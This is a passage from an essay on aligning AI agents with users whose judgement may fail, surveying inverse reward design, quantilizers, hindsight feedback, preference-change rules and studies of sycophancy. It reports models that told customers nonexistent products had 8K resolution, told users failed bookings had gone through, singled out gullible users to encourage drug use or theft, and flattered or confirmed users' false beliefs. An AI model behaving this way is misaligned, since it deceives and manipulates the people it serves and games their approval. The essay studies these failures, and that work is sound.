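An agent could instead limit how far it extends the user's judgement. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight into it.

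Inverse reward design starts from the fact that there was no lava where Alice tested the robot. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so her reward function isn't evidence of how she values lava. The robot considers many reward functions that would have worked about equally well on Alice's test map. It then compares each route's worst result under those functions and picks the route whose worst result is best.

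Suppose each step has a reward of −1. The direct route takes 6 steps, 2 of them on lava, and the route around the lava takes 10. The robot is uncertain whether a square of lava is worth −5, 0 or 5.

| Route | Lava worth −5 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −16 | −6 | 4 | −6 |
| Around the lava | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava still drives through it if it maximises the average reward, but goes around it if it assumes the worst.

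In the simulated experiment, the test map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the new maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that took the reward literally drove into lava much more often than robots that used inverse reward design. The method worked even when the robot had no lava sensor and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when they first had to classify every square as dirt, grass or target. Robots that took the reward literally could then mistake lava for the target. Robots that used inverse reward design had more trouble finding reward functions that matched the right behaviour and judging how uncertain to be about them.

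An agent like this might have saved the woman's money. Her rule about smooth returns came from other products, so the agent wouldn't have treated it as evidence about private funds, even without knowing why the rule fails there.

However, it would have needed to know where the rule came from. In the experiment, the robot has the exact map that Alice used. An agent could get something similar for savings from a user's bank statements, but nobody has a record of the situations that formed a person's ideas about loyalty or fairness. The method also assumes that the designer's reward works well in the situations it was written for, and that her errors are simple and not systematically biased. The robot also avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of "a giant pot of gold", and expect that asking the designer further questions will be important.

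An agent can fill some gaps in its instructions without asking anyone. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which can almost never cover every possibility. If a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas for 200 dollars, neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Law and custom supply the missing terms. The paper suggests building AI systems that can fill gaps in their instructions in the same way.

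The savings agent, for example, could have followed the custom that an adviser checks a fund's accounts before recommending it. Such an agent needs to know a community's standards but not the user's errors. This works only where a community has standards, and nobody has any for the creatures in Dai's computer game.

### Agents that optimise less

An agent can also protect its user by searching less hard for the best option. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

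A quantilizer starts from a set of actions that people ordinarily take. It ranks them by its utility function, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to how often people take it. If q is 0.1, the quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as a person to take any given action.

Suppose one in a thousand of the funds that ordinary investors choose is fraudulent, and the fraudulent funds have the smoothest returns.

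| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of picking a fraudulent fund |
|---|---|
| 1 (copies ordinary investors) | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100% |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely to be fine, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. The agent doesn't need a theory of the user's errors or the ability to recognise a bad option. But someone has to supply a mostly safe set of actions, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where it would come from. Outside the reliable region, what people ordinarily do may be unsafe, or there may be nothing they ordinarily do.

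The protection also weakens if the agent chooses its actions one at a time. Suppose a harmful scheme has five steps, and people take each step a tenth of the time for innocent reasons. If the steps are independent, a person takes all five about once in 100,000 times. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of actions at each step, and whose utility function favours the scheme, takes all five every time. If it instead kept the top tenth of whole plans, it would carry out the scheme at most once in 10,000 times.

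*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limited optimisation of this kind is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it makes an agent worse at everything, including harmless tasks. A developer competing on performance would find this objection hard to ignore. The objection applies less to an agent that limits itself only in unfamiliar situations, but that agent again has to recognise those situations.

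*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assumes the worst about anything it hasn't learned to predict. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a set level, such as 95 per cent, then picks the plan whose worst result under any of those models is best.

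For example, suppose the agent has three models with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. A new plan is worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 under them, and a familiar plan is worth 0.5 under all three. At a level of 85 per cent, the agent considers only the two most probable models. The new plan is worth at least 0.7 under both, so the agent chooses it. At 95 per cent, the agent considers all three models and keeps to the familiar plan, because the new one could be worth only 0.1.

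An agent this cautious would hardly ever try anything, so it can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a human. It does this more often when it thinks the mentor might do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. With suitable settings, it is also very unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, and its designers don't have to say which events they fear. However, the ideal agent's behavior can't be computed, so a real agent would have to approximate it.

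The mentor doesn't have to recognise danger, an advantage over methods that rely on a person to step in. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might not notice that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry it out. But the guarantee covers only what the agent does. If the user, as mentor, buys a fraudulent fund, she has set the precedent herself. The agent also takes its rewards as given, so the guarantee doesn't protect against rewards that reflect the user's bad judgement.

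### Alignment under certain conditions

If every method works only within limits, a definition of alignment could include those limits. Stuart Armstrong has suggested that an AI is aligned with people only in certain circumstances and at certain levels of power. By that definition, the savings agent would have been aligned when it compared five bank accounts but not when it searched thousands of products, even if its motives were the same in both cases.

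This is probably the least demanding way to meet Dai's challenge, because it requires stating where the user's judgement works but not how it fails elsewhere. It also accepts the weak conclusion, since the limits exist because the user can be wrong beyond them.

A contributor to a forum discussion of quantilizers proposed a modest standard that does not require drawing the boundary. An algorithm has "good alignment" if it helps a person work faster and better without doing anything more dangerous than the person would have done alone. The savings agent fails this test because the woman would not have found the fund without it. But the test is too lenient if the person is dangerous to begin with. It is also hard to apply to tasks nobody could do alone, because there is no human attempt to compare with.

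### Feedback once the results are known

A user may judge a result much better than she can predict it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training on human feedback with training on feedback that evaluators give after seeing the consequences. In the main test, a chatbot helps customers choose between three products. The chatbot can see all the products' features, but the customers have to ask about them.

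A purchase that meets the customer's requirement scores higher the closer its price is to the cheapest suitable product's. One that doesn't scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. With feedback at the end of the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose during training while this measure of real benefit fell below zero. One trained model told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had that resolution, when none did.

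With hindsight feedback, a separate language model simulated the result of the purchase, and the evaluator saw that result before giving a rating. Satisfaction and real benefit then rose together, and the chatbot told the customer that no option had 8K resolution. The method works because the chatbot can't influence the simulated result by raising the customer's hopes, so even an inaccurate simulation gives it no incentive to lie. Most of the evidence comes from language-model evaluators, but Liang and colleagues also report that people in an online study were better off and more satisfied.

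Such training removes the effect of a user's false expectations without modelling them. It depends on results appearing in time, or in a faithful simulation, and on the user judging them well. The fraudulent fund looked excellent for nine years, so feedback after one year or even eight would have favoured it. Dai's machine user would give an arbitrary number to an unfamiliar outcome even if it saw clearly what had happened.

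*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favours myopic training, which is close to the opposite of hindsight feedback. People's approval of each step guides the agent, which learns nothing from consequences beyond a short period. This can stop an agent from learning elaborate schemes whose rewards come later. But unlike hindsight feedback, it relies on the user's foresight. Which method is safer depends on whether the user is better at judging proposals or results, and this differs between tasks. For example, a cook can judge a soup by tasting it, while a patient has to judge an operation before it happens.

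### Paralysis, and questions that corrupt

Dai doubted that caution and questions would be enough. He expected that even an aligned AI would face many choices it could neither settle by itself nor safely ask him about, since the question might corrupt his values. A cautious AI might be paralysed or have to make many poor decisions because they seem safe, while a less cautious one might corrupt him despite trying hard not to.

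An agent that asks a player whether it may shut down the game with the creatures has to describe them. The player will probably agree if the agent calls them a background process and refuse if it calls them a people. The agent could give both descriptions, but it would still have to choose which details to include and which to put first. To choose fairly, it needs some idea of how descriptions sway its user, which is already part of a user model.

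Dai's objection is much weaker for everyday questions. Asking whether someone wants coffee or tea is unlikely to change who they are, and waiting for the answer does little harm. The danger grows as choices become stranger and delays more harmful, so it is greatest where the user's judgement is least reliable.

Rohin Shah hoped to solve the problem by training the people who supervise an AI not to have these failures. He noted that this would make the technical task look much easier. Under Christiano's distinction between trainers and users, this would help only with the trainers. Users can learn too, and a short course on investment fraud might have saved the woman's money. But then whoever designs the course, instead of the agent, has to know what people get wrong.

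### The rules that developers write

Developers already give their models written rules about users who may be mistaken. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude to look beyond a user's immediate request to the goals behind it and the user's unstated standards. It also tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term wellbeing. When autonomy and wellbeing conflict because a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards autonomy.

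The constitution warns against both flattering and lecturing people. It allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. This standard uses a small version of the idealised user, and Claude has to estimate what the user would endorse.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on the user's decision. The assistant should not flatter users or simply agree with them. It should volunteer relevant information and voice concerns when a conversation becomes troubling, but the user makes the final decision.

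Under either document, the savings agent should have told the woman that such smooth returns are suspicious. If she had insisted, the decision would have been hers under the Model Spec, and the constitution's preference for autonomy supports the same outcome. Both developers rely on the model's general knowledge of people to recognise when a concern is worth raising, and neither claims to have a full theory of human error. Models may not follow these rules, and training on users' approval can push them towards flattery.

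### Deciding for someone who can't

Courts and doctors have long had to decide what serves a person whose judgement has failed. Under one standard, substituted judgement, a representative tries to make the decision the person would have made. If a patient in a coma had always refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, the representative would refuse one too. Under the other standard, best interests, the representative chooses what is best for the person. In the United States, representatives commonly use substituted judgement if they know enough about the patient's wishes, and best interests if they don't.

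England and Wales use the best-interests standard, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Whoever decides must still consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, so the two standards are more similar in practice than their names suggest.

Substituted judgement requires something like a user model, because the representative has to separate the person's settled views from the effects of illness. It helps little if the person never had a view on the matter, as with Dai's machine user outside its reliable region. The best-interests standard can still be used there, but only if somebody can say what is good for the person.

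Neither standard applies until someone has established that the person can't make the decision. Under the 2005 Act, everyone must assume that an adult can decide until it is proved otherwise, and an unwise choice is not in itself proof. To have capacity, a person must be able to understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. Any inability must come from an impairment of the mind or brain. A person who lacks capacity for one decision may still have it for another.

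An agent could borrow the practice of testing a user's ability separately for each decision. But the woman with the savings had no impairment, so under the Act the choice was hers. The law provides for impaired people making ordinary decisions, not for the healthy people facing extraordinary ones in Dai's argument. A healthy adult asked about the creatures in the game may be no more able to answer than a confused patient asked about surgery, and no court has had to consider what follows from that.

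### The charge of paternalism

An agent that looks for its user's mistakes can be accused of paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A competent adult may reasonably resent a machine that treats her wishes as signs of error. The accusation is more serious if the agent has a detailed model of her mistakes, because the model always gives it a reason to think it knows better than she does.

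One reply is that correcting a false belief doesn't override anyone's aims. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, Mill thinks people should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child or not in his right mind. By this standard, the savings agent should have warned the woman, but freezing her money because she might one day be cheated would have gone too far.

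Another reply is that the agent influences its user whatever it does. It chose one fund out of thousands to show the woman, so its judgement had already affected her decision. This is a good argument for choosing carefully what to show, but it doesn't justify refusing an order.

A user can also choose her own limits in advance. She might tell her agent to wait a week before any purchase that uses more than half of her savings, even if she later objects. But she may have good reasons to change her mind, and the agent then has to choose between her earlier instruction and her current one. The same difficulty arises with the man who plans his bedtime in the morning and regrets the plan at night.

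A warning avoids most of these problems, and it requires only a rough idea of where the user's judgement fails. The agent can say "You haven't bought a fund like this before, and nobody has audited its accounts" without diagnosing the woman's errors. A warning wouldn't help with the loan to her brother, because she would learn nothing new from it.

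## When the agent's help changes the user's judgement

Asking, waiting and warning all depend on the user judging as well after the agent's help as before it. But daily advice partly shapes the people who take it. If the help changes how well a user judges, the agent is partly responsible for shifting her reliable region while it works.

Dai was worried about value corruption, a change in a person's values that the person would have rejected beforehand if they had reflected on it well. Many changes are harmless. For example, a man whose agent gets him to try opera may come to love it, a change he wouldn't have objected to beforehand.

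### How help can corrupt a user's values

Dai described several ways an agent could corrupt its user while sincerely trying to help. One is to give the user so much power, or such strange circumstances, that the user's moral development can't keep up. Suppose an agent makes a shopkeeper a billionaire within a month. His ideas about fairness come from dealing with a dozen suppliers, and he now has to decide whether to close a factory that employs half a town. His values may not apply to that decision, or may give an essentially random answer. If he had grown rich over thirty years, he could have made smaller mistakes first and learned from them.

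An agent could also offer options that some part of the user's motivation can't resist. Dai had in mind stronger versions of addiction to video games and social media. The user would take such an option every time, like the woman who eats any cake put in front of her, and an agent that learned from the user's choices would conclude that the user loved it.

Even finding out what a user likes can be dangerous. An agent that tries thousands of options and keeps the ones its user rates highest is also, in effect, searching for flaws in the user's values. If it composes ten thousand songs to suit a user's taste, the song she rates highest may be one she can't stop playing but doesn't enjoy.

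Finally, the user may ask for help with a moral question, such as what a person owes to strangers, and get a persuasive but wrong argument. Nobody can look up the right answer to such a question, so neither the user nor the agent may ever discover the mistake.

Dai accepted that some of this would happen without AI, since new technologies have always brought new temptations. He expected AI to make it worse by speeding up such technologies more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle them.

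A commenter objected that anyone who minds being corrupted already values not being corrupted. The commenter argued that an aligned AI would share that value, and that a very intelligent one would foresee the danger at least as well as Dai had. Dai replied that other people may not have thought of the danger or may not care about it, and that under some alignment schemes their AIs would care no more than they do. This reply is good if the agent matches its user's present concerns, but weaker if the agent aims at what an idealised user would want, because that user would probably care about the danger. Even then, the agent still has to know which changes count as corruption.

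### Which preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study an agent that can change the preferences used to judge it. In their model, the score a user gives an action depends on her state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change that state, so she may score the same action badly before the change and well after it.

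Suppose an agent picks one activity for a woman's next two evenings. She currently rates an evening of novels 5, puzzle games 3 and online gambling −6. Novels don't change her tastes. After one evening of puzzles she would rate puzzles 9, and after one evening of gambling she would rate gambling 10. The second evening doesn't change her tastes any further.

Let R₀ be her scores on the first evening, R₁ her scores on the second and R₂ her scores when both are over. If the agent chooses a on the first evening and b on the second, it could maximise

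- R₀(a) + R₀(b), which counts only her earlier preferences;
- R₀(a) + R₁(b), which counts the preferences she has at the time;
- R₂(a) + R₂(b), which counts only her later preferences.

| Activity on both evenings | Earlier preferences | Preferences at the time | Later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 5 + 5 = **10** | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Puzzle games | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 9 = **12** | 9 + 9 = 18 |
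| Gambling | −6 − 6 = −12 | −6 + 10 = 4 | 10 + 10 = **20** |

Each rule recommends a different activity, although they all use the woman's own scores and nobody has made a mistake in adding them up.

Carroll and colleagues find serious problems with all three rules, though each sounds reasonable. The woman's later self has hindsight, and her self on each evening is the one who has to live through it. If only her earlier preferences count, the agent seems to have no reason to change them.

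An agent that scores each action by the user's preferences at the time will do things she objects to if she then comes to like them for long enough. In the example, gambling overtakes puzzles from the eleventh evening onwards. In the paper's own example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because he doesn't want it, but it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each later one 100. Converting him gives a higher total score if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, for permanent changes between two sets of preferences, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about if the new preferences allow a higher average score in the long run.

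Counting only the user's later preferences makes manipulation even easier, because it ignores the user's original objections. The system then has an incentive to convert Bob even if it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback resembles this rule, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

A system that counts only a user's earlier preferences can lock them in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a conspiracy theorist and convert him back if he stops believing. Asking him again at regular intervals may not help, because he will say he wants to stay as he is.

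This rule doesn't even stop the agent from changing its user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he knows it may not make him happy. Once he becomes a poet, he will hate it. An agent that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, which is a loss of 10 per step by the standards he holds as a poet.

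Most people would say that gambling corrupts the woman and that the agent should follow her earlier preferences. But suppose that the −6 and the 10 are her scores for practising the violin, which she can't bear on the first evening and loves from then on. The numbers are the same, but many people would now want the agent to persist. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the agent's influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's. The scores leave out whatever makes the gambling worse than the violin. This supports Dai's weak conclusion, because a definition of alignment that refers only to the user's preferences, even if it includes all of them at every time, can't distinguish the two cases.

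### Rules that limit the agent's influence

Carroll and colleagues also compare five less obvious rules:

| What the agent maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The scores the user would have given if her preferences had developed without the agent | Gives up on helping her develop better ones, and can still push her away from the preferences it uses |
| Her scores at the time, using only plans that leave the development of her preferences unchanged | May leave the agent with almost nothing to do |
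| Her score for the next step only | Makes the agent less capable, and some harmful influence pays off at once |
| Her scores under one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to justify the choice, and the agent may still lead her away from those preferences |
| An outcome at least as good as having no agent, by every set of preferences she could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

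A clickbait headline misleads the reader to get a click today, but makes them trust the service less tomorrow. A system that plans only one step ahead will use clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it. Shorter planning therefore removes the incentive to convert Bob (unless later preferences are the ones that count) but creates an incentive to mislead the reader.

The rule about correct preferences covers the idealised user. Carroll and colleagues class Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition under it, along with attempts to correct for a person's biases. They don't object when the chosen preferences lead to good behaviour, but choosing them is the hard part.

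In the example, the strictest rule would allow only novels, if the woman would have spent her evenings reading them anyway. It would rule out both puzzles and gambling because she currently prefers to read. It would also mean that she never learns the violin.

The paper concludes that all eight rules either lead to undesirable influence or are too cautious, and that a straightforward solution may not exist. Its examples are very small, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would. They also leave out people's preferences about their own preferences, except where these are indirectly reflected in the scores. This omission matters because such preferences can tell an agent which changes a user rejects, as when a woman says "never let me start gambling." But as with any limit set in advance, she may later change her mind for good reasons.

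Carroll and colleagues give their agent complete knowledge of the user's possible preferences and of how each action changes them. A perfect user model would therefore not solve the problem. The agent could use it to predict that gambling will change the woman's tastes, but not to determine whether that change is a reason to avoid gambling. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

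### What agents learn from approval

An agent can learn to exploit its users even if nobody intends it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users, whose replies and ratings came from other language models. Some users wanted to talk about a personal problem or make a booking, some were considering something harmful, such as smoking for the first time, and others asked about politics.

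At first, almost all of the main model's behaviour was acceptable. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users exploitable in the conversations about personal problems. Even when just 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It had in effect learned a user model good enough to pick out the gullible, and used it much as the manager of the fraudulent fund used his.

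Safeguards only partly worked. Adding conventional safety data improved the model's results on standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. When a second model screened out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

These results support premise 2, since training on approval led the models to exactly the cases where users approve of replies that are bad for them. But the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies. The study shows what training can do if such users exist, even in small numbers, but not how many real people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement they later regret.

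On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. With real users, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

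The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update based on the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

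This shows that a developer can mistake real people's immediate approval for success. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### What flattery does to users

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from differences in who seeks it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compares people who talked to a flattering AI model about a conflict and people who talked to one that didn't flatter. Those who used the flattering model were less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

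A possible explanation is that the flattering model was much less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. The study measured what people said they would do, and some people are better off not repairing a quarrel. But a user who hears only her own side is less able to judge whether she should, and these users rated the flattering model higher even though it told them less about the other side.

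In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025 to see how often such things happen in ordinary use. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Another Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

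Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1 per cent on software.

False beliefs typically began with the user. For instance, a user suspected that colleagues were watching him and asked whether he was crazy. The assistant confirmed the suspicion, and he built on that confirmation. The assistant rarely invented a false belief outright.

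Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. In this sample they detected no case where the assistant had distorted a user's value judgements, which is the category closest to value corruption. The study is therefore much better evidence that assistants can damage beliefs than that they corrupt values. However, the researchers could not have detected a change in values that the user herself hadn't noticed.

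### Approval now and endorsement later

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is only a correlation, because people who come for reassurance may rate everything more generously, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less flattering conversation. The share of risky conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the choice of what to rate had changed.

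The ratings differed when the harm had actually occurred. Conversations in which users had acted or made value judgements against their own values got far fewer thumbs-ups than average, often because the users regretted what they had done. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had written, and later wrote that "it wasn't me". But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still got more thumbs-ups than average, and most of those users still held those beliefs afterwards.

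Waiting for users' later verdicts would therefore have caught many of the regretted messages but missed most of the delusions. A user's later endorsement, like the heroin addict's, is poor evidence if the agent's help has damaged the user's judgement. Feedback given in hindsight and the rule that counts only later preferences have the same limit.

Instead of training on raw ratings, a developer can use a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, trained by Anthropic, on 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement. When they picked the answers the model scored highest, from up to 32 per prompt, such behaviour became neither much more nor much less common, so using the reward model did not correct for it.

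### When the user reasons perfectly

A simulation suggests that these delusions don't depend on the users' own weaknesses. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who updates every belief exactly as probability theory requires. In the simulation, this user could still become dangerously confident in a false belief after a long conversation, partly because of the chatbot's flattery. The effect persisted when the chatbot couldn't state anything false, and when the user knew that it might be flattering them.

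A calculation separate from their model shows how true statements can mislead. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her neighbour is spying on her. Each fact about him has a two-thirds chance of looking suspicious if he is spying and a one-third chance if he isn't. The chatbot tells her five suspicious facts, all true. If she assumes it picked them at random, each fact doubles the odds, which reach 32 to 1, so she becomes 97 per cent sure. If she allows a 10 per cent chance that it mentions only facts that fit her suspicion, she still ends up 68 per cent sure. If it does mention only such facts, the five reports should not have changed her estimate.

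These results are about a simplified user and don't show how often real people spiral, but they do affect the strong conclusion. An agent with a list of human biases would find none in this user and might conclude that her verdicts were safe to follow. As in the installation log example, the agent would need to know what she infers from what it shows her. An agent that always gave a fair selection of the facts would need to know even less about her.

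### Agents with more influence

The evidence from present assistants supports premise 1, but in familiar situations rather than the strange ones Dai describes. The users in these studies asked about quarrels, partners and colleagues, and their judgement failed because the assistant agreed with them too readily. An agent that only avoided unfamiliar situations would not have protected them.

Premise 2 has strong support in simulation and one prominent case in a real product. In both, outsiders could see that something was wrong. OpenAI's testers sensed the problem within weeks at most, and another language model could recognise most of the replies that encouraged drug use. Dai worries about agents whose arguments no person can fault and whose effects on a user's values no test would reveal. None of the studies examined such an agent, so it isn't safe to apply their percentages to one. Greater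 ability could make an agent better at exploiting its user, or better at noticing that it is doing so and at explaining the other side of a quarrel, depending partly on what developers reward.

Even an agent that never corrupted its own user would have to deal with agents working for other people. Dai thought attackers would have an advantage. An attacker who wants to change a person's values can easily measure success by checking whether the person now says or does what the attacker wanted, and an AI can learn from that. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to score that. Christiano agreed that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values, though he and Dai disagreed mildly about how much priority the problem deserves.

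An agent could protect its user by blocking every message from outside, including those from friends, who might be repeating what some other AI had told them. Dai thought this would badly stunt the user's moral development. It would also work better for people who are sure they already have the right values than for people who are still working theirs out.
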